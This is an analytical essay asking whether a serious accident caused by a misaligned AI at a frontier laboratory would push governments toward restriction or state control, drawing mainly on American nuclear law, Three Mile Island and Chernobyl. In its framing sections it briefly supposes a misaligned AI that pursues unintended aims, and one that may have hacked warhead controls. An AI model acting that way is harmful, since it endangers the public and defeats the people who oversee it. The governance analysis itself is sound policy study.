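# Whether a serious AI accident would push governments toward restriction or toward state control

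## Restriction, state control and how to compare accidents

After some serious technological accidents, regulators tightened the rules, costs rose and companies stopped building. After others, most of them inside military programs, work continued under closer state control. Researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) look to this record because an AI system may one day do serious harm, and nobody knows how governments would respond. The accident considered here would involve a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It would happen at a frontier laboratory, a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind that develops the most capable general-purpose models.

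The claim under test is that accidents in civilian industries bring restriction and stagnation, while accidents in military programs leave the program intact or tighten state control over it. If this is right, the response to a serious AI accident depends largely on which kind of program a frontier laboratory resembles, which isn't obvious. Private companies own the laboratories, much as utilities own reactors, but national security officials are increasingly interested in what the laboratories build.

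Both possibilities come up in one online discussion. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island to argue that a catastrophe traceable to a large technology company would nearly shut down AI research. The post responds to a pessimistic comparison with COVID-19, which killed millions without making governments take pandemics more seriously, by arguing that a pandemic is a natural event, while a meltdown leaves the public with an industry to blame. One commenter objected that the real pressure had been against military uses of nuclear power, which seemed to enjoy "general immunity against real regulation". The commenter imagined an AI incident after which the public could no longer buy powerful processors but the laboratories carried on.

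The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a research institute in Washington, also used Three Mile Island to warn that an AI accident could set the United States back against its competitors. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) discusses state control in a scenario where AI systems begin to improve AI systems very quickly. The paper recommends that the federal government halt the dangerous system's development and secure the model. It then suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the United States would probably nationalize AI development. A forecast of state control can therefore begin with a halt. The LessWrong post similarly combines restriction with state control, because it compares the likely response to the one after September 11, 2001, when Washington created new security agencies and enlarged its intelligence budgets. In that future, companies might face a near shutdown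 while the state would grow.

### What the terms mean

Restriction is government action that forbids, limits or delays an activity, or raises its cost, whoever carries out the activity. Stagnation is a lasting halt or slowdown in building or developing a technology, whether or not rules caused it. Stagnation can occur without restriction, as when investors abandon an unregulated technology, and an industry can grow under heavy rules, as commercial aviation has.

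State control is government power to direct a technology's development or use. Ordinary licensing does not give the government that power. An agency can refuse a nuclear plant or attach conditions to it, but a company decides whether to propose one. American nuclear law contains examples of state control through ownership, command and custody.

Ownership is the plainest form of state control. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of all plants that produced fissionable material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction), except research facilities too small to supply a bomb. The Commission also took title to all such material in the country, present and future, and had to compensate anyone who lost property this way. Nationalization, the transfer of a private company or its controlling shares to the state,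 also counts as state ownership.

A government can direct a private facility without owning it. Under a provision now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, once Congress declares a war or national emergency, the Commission may suspend licences, take back nuclear material, or order a licensed private plant to operate. It may send people in to run the plant, and the government must pay for any damage this causes. A government can also gradually accumulate powers over private laboratories without taking ownership, a process some writers on AI call soft nationalization.

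Custody is physical and procedural possession of the dangerous items themselves. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in The President and the Bomb, an online reference work on nuclear command, distinguishes it from the authority to use a weapon. Under President Truman, the civilian Commission held almost the whole stockpile. From the Eisenhower years onward, the military held nearly every weapon but could not use one without presidential authority. Custody can also be separate from ownership, since the 1946 Act allowed a private researcher to keep material that belonged to the Commission. The closest thing in AI is possession of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. The analogy is imperfect because a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with a warhead. *AI Emergency Preparedness* warns that the spread of an unsecured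 model could be irreversible.

Under these definitions, a government can adopt restriction, state control, both or neither, and there are examples of all four. The two examples in the lower row of the table come from *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that shaped technology policy, compiled by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

| | Restriction | No restriction |
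|---|---|---|
| **State control** | Atomic Energy Act of 1946: private citizens may not own plants that produce bomb material, and the state owns them | Emergency order to a private nuclear plant to keep running |
| **No state control** | Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill: tankers need double hulls, but private companies still own and direct them | Virus research after COVID-19, up to December 2023: some attempts at a ban, no significant change of policy |

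The 1946 Act restricted everyone except the government. It made private production of fissionable material a crime while the state went on making bombs. Similarly, a government that took over an AI laboratory would still have to decide whether to stop the work there or speed it up.

An AI disaster could also end up in the bottom right cell. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon and the laboratories then argue that they must hurry to build a better defence against pandemics. In a comment on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, Rob Bensinger thought it entirely plausible that a disaster would delay human-level AI, and also that it would bring it sooner.

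The table shows a weakness in the military half of the claim. "Intact or under tighter custody" covers both no change and more state control, so many outcomes would confirm it. The claim would be weakened if an accident led a government to severely restrict or end a military program.

### How American nuclear technology divided

American nuclear technology began as an Army project during the Second World War. Congress rejected the first postwar bill, which the Army backed, because it left the military too much power. The 1946 Act instead moved the whole program to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that also made the weapons. The Act allowed no private commercial use, and Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call the result "a virtual Government monopoly". The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own and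 run reactors under licence, though the state kept title to the fuel (until 1964, according to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*) and sole control of weapons. Walker and Wellock, historians at the agency that now regulates American reactors, attribute the change mostly to the cold war. Officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian atomic power, and one commissioner spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". From 1954 the Commission built weapons, promoted commercial reactors and regulated their safety, duties that Walker and Wellock judge incompatible within one agency. Accidents play no part in their account of either law.

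### Five questions for each accident

The words "civilian" and "military" bundle together several things that could each affect a government's response. Five questions help to pull them apart.

1. Who owned and ran the technology? A government can refuse a private operator a licence, fine it or take it over. When the state is the operator, regulators have to restrict their own government, and they may lack the power. The 1954 Act required a licence of any "person" who wanted a reactor and then defined "person" so as to leave out the Commission itself.

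2. Did the state need it for defence? The 1946 Act put defence above every other aim, and it obliged the President to fix the output of fissionable material at least once a year. Under such a schedule a long safety shutdown costs weapons. Defence need usually goes with state ownership, but a state can own a plant it could do without, or depend on one that it doesn't own.

3. Did substitutes exist? Utilities in the 1950s could burn fossil fuels instead, and Walker and Wellock note that atomic power was certain to cost more. A utility that gave up on reactors could still sell electricity. A weapons program that gave up plutonium and enriched uranium could not still make atomic bombs.

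4. Who learned of the accident, and when? The 1946 Act treated data on the production of fissionable material as secret, with penalties up to death for anyone who disclosed it in order to injure the United States. Public pressure cannot follow an accident that the public hasn't heard of. Even an open disaster may have a hidden cause. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city while experts argued over whether an AI system had hacked its controls. A year later the evidence points to AI, and the explosion is no longer news.

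5. Who could pay for the damage? The 1954 Act made companies promise to hold the government harmless for any damage from the nuclear material they used. Such a promise is worth as much as the company behind it. When the damage exceeds the company's means, either the victims go without or the state pays, and a state that pays may want shares or a say in return. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use the comparison, notes that some already study nuclear liability law, with its caps, compulsory insurance and government indemnities, as a model for AI catastrophes.

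In American nuclear technology, state ownership, military purpose, lack of a substitute and secrecy tended to occur together. Weapons plants had all four, while commercial power stations differed on most of them. If an accident at a weapons plant brought no restriction, the reason may have been the need for weapons, but it may also have been the secrecy. The most informative cases are therefore mixed ones, such as a military accident that happened in public or a military technology with a ready replacement. Frontier AI laboratories are also a mixed case, because they are private companies whose products matter for defence.

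### Counterfactuals and famous accidents

An accident's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, known as the counterfactual, and comparing the years before and after an accident is a poor substitute. American utilities, for instance, had already cancelled many planned reactors before Three Mile Island. The essay *AGI timelines ignore the social factor at their peril* treats the stagnation of nuclear power after 1979 as a precedent for AI, so its argument requires an estimate of how many reactors utilities would have built without the accident.

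The same problem arises with state control, where it gets less attention. No accident prompted Congress to create the most complete government monopoly in American nuclear history. If the US government took over a frontier laboratory after a disaster, the disaster might have caused the takeover, or it might have affected only the timing of a step that rivalry with China would have brought anyway. Trends from before the accident, comparisons with countries that had no accident, and the reasons officials recorded at the time help distinguish these possibilities. The recorded reasons deserve some suspicion, because officials readily cite a recent accident to support measures they have wanted for years.

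Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a public problem. Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* and found that most such events change which issues dominate a field of policy. He also found that interest groups often try to widen the issue or contain it. The effect varied with the kind of event and the groups already active in the field.

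Well-known accidents give a distorted picture of how often accidents lead to new policy. Ten of the twelve entries on AI Impacts' list record a definite response, from new treaties to research ethics boards. But AI Impacts was looking for events whose resulting policies mattered to an industry for decades, so an accident that changed nothing was unlikely to be included. All three of its nuclear accidents happened at power stations. The term "warning shot", which here means a harmful but survivable AI event that could change what governments and the public are willing to do, raises a similar problem. One definition that AI Impacts quotes also requires the event to reduce the risk of later catastrophe, so it assumes from the start that a warning shot has a useful effect.

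The distortion probably makes both halves of the claim look stronger than they are. Civilian accidents become famous partly because large consequences followed, while those that led only to a repair and a short report are forgotten. The military programs that people know about are disproportionately those that lasted, since few outsiders would have noticed if a government had quietly closed a dangerous project after an accident. Where a full register of accidents exists, it is a better starting point than a list of famous ones because it includes the accidents after which nothing happened.

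## Three Mile Island, 1979: tighter rules for an industry already losing orders

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station in the Susquehanna River, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. In 1979 it had two reactors, run by the utility Metropolitan Edison for its parent company, General Public Utilities (GPU). At about 4 a.m. on March 28, the pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept giving off heat and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, the operators unknowingly made things worse. Their instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so they did not realize that cooling water was escaping as steam. Another gauge suggested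 that the system had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency supply. The core overheated and about half of it melted.

Nobody died, and very little of the most dangerous material escaped. Walker's NRC-sponsored history, *Three Mile Island* (2004), estimates that the core held about 64 million curies of radioactive iodine, which can cause thyroid cancer. Fewer than 20 curies reached the atmosphere. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. A University of North Carolina team argued in 1997 that the releases had raised rates of leukaemia and lung cancer, but the researchers whose data the team had reused disagreed. A University of Pittsburgh study followed about 32,000 residents until 1998 and found almost exactly the number of cancers expected without an accident.

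### What the government and the industry did

President Carter announced an independent inquiry on April 5 and chose John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead it. The White House excluded anyone known for strong views for or against nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission presented its findings on October 30. According to Walker, its members thought the equipment had been good enough and that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. They criticized the operators' training and the layout of the control room. They also found that neither the NRC nor Babcock and Wilcox, the reactor's designer, had made sure that other plants learned from a 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A similar sequence of events had begun there, but an operator stopped the leak in time.

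The Commission concluded that the NRC, as it then stood, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. None of the Commission's 44 recommendations called for a ban on reactors. A proposal to call for a moratorium on new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the members.

The NRC had meanwhile decided on its own to stop issuing construction permits and operating licences while it worked out what to change. In his response of December 7, President Carter endorsed this pause but urged the agency to finish within six months and then resume licensing promptly. He also replaced the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie.

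The NRC's action plan and related rules then changed how every plant in the country operated. Owners had to make control-room instruments easier to understand, monitor radiation better and control the hydrogen that an overheated core gives off. The NRC also lists upgrades to piping, backup water supplies and the systems that seal off the containment building. Each plant got a direct telephone line to NRC headquarters and, eventually, at least two inspectors who worked only there. Senior operators faced stricter licensing requirements and spent more time on simulators.

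One of the new rules, in effect from August 1980, barred the NRC from licensing a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. The planning zone reached about 10 miles for direct exposure to radiation and about 50 miles for contaminated food, and state and local governments had to help prepare for both. The industry and many members of Congress saw that a state could block a plant by refusing to cooperate. According to Walker, legislation to let the NRC supply the missing plans failed narrowly in the Senate three times in July 1979.

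The industry also began to police itself, as the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* had said it must. The chief executives of the nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million. They understood that a bad accident at one plant could ruin them all, and they hoped to give the NRC less reason to interfere in management. INPO set standards, inspected and rated plants, and embarrassed the executives whose plants did badly. After it emerged in 1987 that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty, the NRC closed the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the utility's board until it replaced the top managers.

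*The TMI 2 Accident* (2009), an industry account, credits INPO with a steady improvement in plant performance since 1979, but the improvement was slow to start. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, American reactors produced 58 percent of their maximum possible output in 1979, 57 percent in 1987, 70 percent in 1991, and 88 percent in 2000. The NRC was also tightening its own inspections over these years, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

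### Did the accident end American reactor building?

The same agency, the statistical office of the U.S. Department of Energy, counted reactor orders and cancellations for every year since 1953. The table gives its counts for the years around the accident.

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits | Full-power operating licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
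| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| **1979** | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Orders collapsed between 1974 and 1975, four years before the accident. From 1975 to 1978 utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. By the end of 1978 they had already cancelled 53 of the 124 reactors that they would cancel by 2003. They cancelled another 60 from 1979 to 1984. (Walker gives a much lower figure, 28 plants by early 1985. The higher number covers every reactor that a utility had ordered, whether or not anyone had begun to build it.)

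The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman have made the best-known case against blaming the accident, first in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011) and again in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2013. In the 2011 text, they calculate that about 40 percent of all cancellations came before 1979 and that utilities later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, and then they look for other causes.

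Slower growth in demand may have been the most important reason the industry was already losing orders. American electricity consumption grew by about 7 percent a year from around 1960 to the early 1970s, and utilities planned for more of the same. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3 percent. Even the quickest reactors took about five years to build, so utilities had to plan well ahead, and they soon had far more capacity than they needed. Utilities usually aim for a reserve of 15 to 20 percent above peak demand, but the reserve reached 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and it stayed between 30 and 41 percent until at least 1984.

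Money was the other large problem. Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, which hurt companies that had to borrow for years before selling any electricity from a new reactor. Construction costs had been rising quickly well before the accident. Companies had started some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete, so they had to redesign as they built. Costs and delays also grew in France, Germany and Britain, where there had been no comparable reactor accident.

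Koomey and Hultman find a possible trace of the accident in construction times. The shortest times stayed near five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, rose for those begun in 1973, and peaked for those begun in 1974. Reactors from those last two years would have been far enough along in 1979 for new rules to force expensive changes, while plants at an earlier stage were easier to alter. Koomey and Hultman call this suggestive but not conclusive, because slow demand and high interest rates affected the same plants at the same time.

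They conclude that the other factors together mattered more than the accident. This seems right for the collapse of orders, which began before the accident. It's less secure for the 71 cancellations from 1979 on, because they don't estimate how many of these the new rules caused. Their other factors also include the public's loss of faith in the industry, and they name Three Mile Island as a pivotal event in that loss, so they count part of the accident's effect among the other factors.

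Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view. In their account, the United States was aiming for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000 until the accident turned the public against nuclear energy and stopped the reactor fleet from growing. But the fleet grew for another decade, from 69 operable reactors at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had already ordered. Reactors' share of the country's electricity rose from 11 to 19 percent. The goal of 1,000 plants is also a poor guide to what would have happened without the accident. By the Energy Information Administration's count, utilities and government agencies ordered only 259 reactors in the half-century to 2003, and had nearly stopped ordering them by 1975.

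The accident plainly caused the licensing pause, the refits, the emergency-planning rule, INPO and the loss of Unit 2. It probably hastened many of the later cancellations by adding cost and delay to projects already in trouble. AI Impacts, citing the 2013 article, similarly records that the accident reinforced safety regulation that was already increasing. It is hardest to judge whether orders would otherwise have revived in the late 1980s. One industry leader said after the accident that no utility executive would order a reactor "unless he wanted to be certified or committed", but by then executives also faced surplus capacity and huge cost overruns. The accident may have prolonged a slump that had already begun.

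### The polls, the film and the official statements

Public support for new nuclear plants fell quickly. In July 1977 a New York Times–CBS poll found 69 percent of Americans in favour of building more and 21 percent against. By April 5, 1979, the margin had narrowed to 46 to 41. Americans had favoured a plant in their own community by 55 to 33, and now opposed one by 56 to 38. Other polls found less change. Harris measured a fall in support from 57 percent in October 1978 to 52 percent in early April, and in a Gallup survey taken days later 65 percent opposed closing all the reactors then in operation. In May 1986, just after the Chernobyl disaster, 78 percent of Americans opposed building more plants, but a majority of 54 to 41 still opposed shutting the existing ones.

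A film may have influenced how people reacted to the accident. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a utility that covers it up, opened on March 16, 1979, twelve days before the accident. In it, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable. Walker thinks the accident magnified the film's impact, which is plausible, but the polls can't separate the film's effect from the accident's. The earlier surveys predate both, so the fall in support reflects their combined effect and any drift in opinion since 1977 or 1978.

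Official statements conflicted throughout the emergency. Walker's chapter titles quote people at the time. Thursday's is "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site", and Friday's is "Going to Hell in a Handbasket". That Friday, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and small children to leave. Over the weekend experts worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, but by Tuesday they had decided it was no longer a significant problem. The federal health secretary wanted the state to give potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid, to people living perhaps as far as ten miles away. State officials refused because they thought it unnecessary and feared a panic.

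In a poll taken in the first days of April, 69 percent of residents within fifteen miles approved of how the government had handled the emergency. By the following March, only 32 percent of local residents did. In between, a congressman's staff had given reporters the transcripts of the NRC's closed meetings, in which Hendrie compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Two official reports had attacked the agency, and residents had learned that GPU meant to restart the undamaged reactor. The confusion in the control room and in Washington damaged trust mostly after the emergency, when people found out how little the officials had known.

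### Why there was delay and cost instead of a ban

Carter's advisers thought the country needed nuclear power. Oil prices were rising, and in the summer of 1979 Americans worried about running out of gasoline. They also feared that Senator Edward Kennedy or Governor Jerry Brown of California would use antinuclear feeling against Carter in the 1980 election. Walker describes Carter's response as a search for a middle ground. In one speech, Carter called nuclear power an energy source of last resort but said the nation could not do without it. Most of the public opposed closing existing plants, so a pause followed by stricter rules was the obvious compromise.

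The NRC's powers also favoured delay. The agency approves each plant separately and can hold up any of them until it is satisfied. Delay is expensive when interest rates are high. At 20 percent interest, a utility that has already borrowed $1 billion owes another $200 million for each year it waits. By comparison, the NRC fined Metropolitan Edison a record $155,000 for its violations before and during the accident. Without a legal cap, the fine would have been $725,000.

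Unit 1 shows how a delay can grow without anyone deciding on a ban. The accident did not damage it, and GPU had already shut it down just to refuel it, but the NRC ordered it to stay shut. GPU hoped for a quick restart, but in January 1982 an antinuclear group persuaded a federal appeals court that the NRC must consider the psychological stress on people living nearby. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in April 1983. Meanwhile, it came out that two shift supervisors had cheated in their licensing exams and that Metropolitan Edison had given false information about leak tests before the accident. The NRC approved the restart by four votes to one in May 1985, and Unit 1 ran again that October, six and a half years after the accident.

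There is little sign that anyone seriously proposed public ownership. Walker's account of the aftermath covers the arguments inside the White House in detail and mentions no such plan, though someone outside those circles may have suggested one. Carter's staff did debate reorganizing the regulator, because the Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commission and gave its chairman more power. The federal government did take custody of the remains of the melted core, which went to a Department of Energy laboratory in Idaho for study and storage.

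### How long the restriction lasted

The licensing pause was short. The NRC granted two full-power licences in 1980 and four in 1981, as many as in 1978. The new safety requirements lasted much longer, but political pressure on the NRC eventually shifted toward weaker enforcement and faster licensing. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, an article sympathetic to the protest movement, says enforcement grew stronger after 1979 and a Republican Congress attacked it in the 1990s. Procedural reforms in 1989 and the Energy Policy Act of 1992 created a new licensing route. *Nuclear Energy*, a note on the government's reactor statistics, records that by the end of 2011 companies had used it to file 18 applications for 28 reactors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to license reactors faster.

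No utility ordered a reactor between 1979 and 2003, although the NRC was willing to license them for nearly all of that time. The rules that raised costs stayed in force and may be partly to blame, but market conditions explain much of the lack of orders. Three Mile Island's Unit 1 closed in September 2019, fifteen years before its licence ran out. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the reasons for American nuclear plant closures in general.

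### The five questions

Private companies owned and ran Three Mile Island, so the NRC was not restricting another part of the government. That may matter less than it seems, because an independent regulator could evidently keep a state-owned civilian plant closed too. In 1985, regulators forced the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, to shut down all five of its working reactors. According to the Energy Information Administration, two stayed idle for about three years, two for much longer, and the fifth had still not restarted in 2003.

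Neither reactor at Three Mile Island made anything for the military. The argument for keeping nuclear power was the need to limit oil imports, which was strong enough to prevent a long moratorium but not stricter rules.

Nuclear power had plenty of substitutes. Utilities had coal plants and a large surplus of capacity, and a 1978 law had just opened the market to independent producers. Electricity from companies other than utilities grew from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995.

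The public learned of the accident on the day it happened, but for years nobody knew how bad it had been. All the rules of 1979 and 1980 were therefore a response to an accident that looked milder than it was. The first camera went into the core in 1982, and until 1985 engineers had no strong evidence that fuel had melted. Walker believes that if officials had known how bad it was at the time, they would have ordered a full evacuation.

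Removing the fuel took until 1990, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. GPU's shareholders, customers and insurers paid about two-thirds. The rest came from the Department of Energy, the electricity industry, the states of Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and Japan's government and nuclear industry. Walker doesn't mention any government receiving shares in GPU in return for its money. The Japanese, who gave about $18 million, wanted information about the accident and training for their engineers.

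## Chernobyl, 1986: one accident and different national responses

Chernobyl was a civilian power station about 60 miles north of Kiev in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet state owned it, along with every other reactor in the country. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the power ministry operated the stations, while the Ministry of Medium Machine Building designed and built them. The latter ministry also made the country's nuclear weapons. The plant therefore fits badly into a contrast between private civilian industries and state military programs. The accident is useful for comparing national responses because its fallout crossed borders and many governments had to respond at the same time.

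The accident happened during a safety test on the night of April 25–26, 1986. If a station lost its normal electricity supply, its diesel generators needed up to half a minute to take over, and engineers hoped that a turbine still spinning without steam could supply power until then. According to *Chernobyl'* (1987), a secret paper by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the safety authorities never answered a request to approve the test, and the operators went ahead because nobody had refused. They planned to run unit 4 at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but its power collapsed and they could only bring it back to about 200. To reach that level, they had withdrawn most of the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons.

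In Chernobyl's RBMK reactors, cooling water absorbed some neutrons, so the reaction sped up when the water turned to steam, and the extra heat made more steam. During the test the pumps slowed, the water boiled and the power ran out of control. The operators tried an emergency shutdown, which may have made the surge worse because the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction as they entered the core. The explosion destroyed the reactor, and burning graphite carried radioactive material into the air for more than a week. Thirty-one people died in the first months, and officials evacuated about 135,000. Estimates of later deaths range from the United Nations' 4,000 among cleanup workers and evacuees to Greenpeace's 200,000.

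### Secrecy, dismissals and a new ministry

The health ministry saw no need to evacuate the nearby city, according to the first secret report to the Communist Party leadership, which is summarized in the Wilson Center's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986). Officials began the evacuation about 36 hours after the explosion. Moscow acknowledged the accident on April 28, after Swedish instruments detected the fallout.

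On July 3 the Politburo, the party's highest body, discussed the official investigation. The secret record, *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), shows a much franker discussion than the public ever heard. Boris Shcherbina, who led the investigation, put most of the blame on the operators but also described serious flaws in the RBMK reactor. He called RBMKs "potentially dangerous" and reported an expert view that foreign inspectors would ostracize the design. Even so, he proposed finishing the six already under construction and then building no more.

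The weapons ministry defended its reactor. Efim Slavsky, the minister, said dozens of similar reactors worked well, and his deputy, Alexander Meshkov, insisted that the RBMK was safe if operators followed the rules. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, replied that Meshkov had been saying so for 30 years, and took this as a sign that the ministry had not been under scientific, state or party control. State ownership had evidently not given the leadership much control over the reactors' designers. Gorbachev also remarked that the Americans had not started any new nuclear stations since their accident in 1979, but he didn't suggest that the Soviet Union do the same.

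On July 19 the Politburo publicly blamed the accident on "gross breaches" of the rules by plant workers. It also announced trials and dismissed four senior officials, including the head of the nuclear safety committee, a deputy director of the institute that had designed the reactor, and Meshkov (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Blame Atom Disaster on Negligence*, 1986). *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) stresses that the leadership already knew the design was at fault. It kept this secret, but by June 1987 CIA analysts were describing the flaw, using data that Soviet experts had given the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

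The Politburo also created a Ministry of Atomic Energy, which took over the power stations from the power ministry. The new ministry was meant to clarify responsibilities and improve safety and training, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets have shaken up nuclear power industry since disaster*. This tightened state control over an industry the state already owned.

The Soviet government also imposed some restrictions. New rules required more control rods in the core, and engineers added neutron absorbers and changed the fuel. The changes were expected to reduce output at the other RBMK stations by about 10 percent in 1987. But Chernobyl's unit 1 was running again five months after the explosion, and unit 2 followed in November. RBMKs made up nearly half of Soviet nuclear capacity, and the CIA thought the government kept them running out of economic necessity.

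*The Soviet Nuclear Power Program After the Chernobyl Accident* (1987), another secret CIA paper, predicted that the program would lose only three or four of the 35 reactors planned for 1986–90. It forecast that antinuclear opinion would have "only a weak effect" and that capacity would grow from 28 gigawatts in 1985 to about 48 by the end of 1990.

### Glasnost, protest and Ukraine's moratorium

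That forecast failed badly. *The USSR nuclear power*, a paper from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, reports that capacity grew by only 5 gigawatts in the five years after the accident. The CIA's analysts had already allowed for slow factories and late construction, but they had not foreseen how freely Soviet citizens would soon be able to speak and act.

Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, gradually loosened censorship. *USSR* (1987), a CIA briefing from July of that year, mentions an early sign of this, a petition by about 60 Ukrainian scientists against completing Chernobyl's units 5 and 6. The petition was about to be published when Moscow shelved the two reactors, one of them 85 percent complete. By December, *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987), also by the CIA, described nuclear policy as a significant public issue. In 1988 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov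 complained to Gorbachev that officials were obstructing an engineer's account of the disaster.

In April 1989 Boris Semenov, a former senior Soviet nuclear official, said that public opinion had pressed the authorities to close some plants and suspend work on others. NZPA-AP reported in *Nuclear production up* that the planned increase in nuclear output had fallen by more than half, although expansion remained official policy. The restriction came from public pressure, against the wishes of the ministry created to run the industry. The economy was also deteriorating, so protest may not explain the whole shortfall.

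In Ukraine the protests became part of a campaign against rule from Moscow. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* attributes the size of the 1989 demonstrations to the close link between antinuclear and anti-Soviet feeling. Ukraine's parliament imposed a five-year moratorium on new reactors in 1990. The IAEA (2020) records that work stopped on August 2 on a sixth reactor at Zaporozhye and four other new ones. The CIA's *Ukraine* (1991) reports that in the summer of 1991 the parliament claimed primary authority over the republic's nuclear plants. It later decided to close Chernobyl by the end of 1993.

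Ukraine's parliament reversed both decisions on October 21, 1993, voting 221 to 38 to keep Chernobyl open for as long as technically feasible and ending the moratorium early. *Energy-Strapped Ukraine Keeps Chernobyl Open* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) explains why: reactors produced a third of Ukraine's electricity, and Russia, which supplied more than 80 percent of its oil and gas, was raising prices toward world levels. *Ukraine keeps deadly nuclear plant alive* (The Independent) adds that the government had no hard currency and could not rely on its own restive coal miners. Nuclear power was available, but it still left Ukraine dependent on Russia, which also supplied the fuel rods.

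The Independent later pointed to a decline in antinuclear feeling as well. The movement had drawn much of its strength from the cause of independence, and by 1993 Ukraine was independent. But the halt had lasting effects. One reactor at Khmelnitsky joined the grid only in 2004, and World Nuclear News' *Ukraine's parliament approves reactor equipment purchase from Bulgaria* describes two more there as still unfinished.

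Political openness seems to have made the moratorium possible, since there was no such halt in 1986, with the same reactors, owner and accident. The moratorium still did not last, because a freely elected government facing a cold winter had good reasons to want reactors.

### Italy, France and Sweden

Italy adopted an energy plan on March 20, 1986, five weeks before the accident. According to *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017), the plan provided for 2,000 megawatts at Montalto di Castro, another 2,000 at Trino, and sites for two more plants of the same size. In November 1987 Italians voted by large majorities to repeal three nuclear provisions. These had let the government overrule towns that refused a site, provided payments to towns that accepted one, and allowed the state utility to participate in reactors abroad. None of the three questions proposed closing a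 reactor.

The government went further than the vote required. It suspended the Trino project, shut the old Latina plant and ordered a safety review at Caorso. By 1990 Italy had given up nuclear power. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* suggests that politicians may have used the accident partly as an excuse to end a program they already knew was in serious trouble.

France went on building, though most of the reactors it completed were already under construction. The CIA judged it the most firmly committed to nuclear power of the large West European countries. Sweden took an intermediate course. A 1980 referendum, held after the Three Mile Island accident, had led its parliament to promise to end nuclear power by 2010. After Chernobyl, parliament set dates in the mid-1990s for closing the first two reactors, then dropped those dates in 1991. All twelve Swedish reactors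 stayed in service until 1999.

| | Owner of the reactors | Nuclear weapons | Share of electricity from reactors | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | State | Soviet, until independence | About a third (1993) | Moratorium, 1990–93 |
| Italy | State | No | Under 5 percent (1986) | All reactors closed by 1990 |
| France | State | Yes | About 70 percent (1986) | Construction continued |
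| Sweden | State and private companies | No | About half (1986) | Early closures promised, then postponed |

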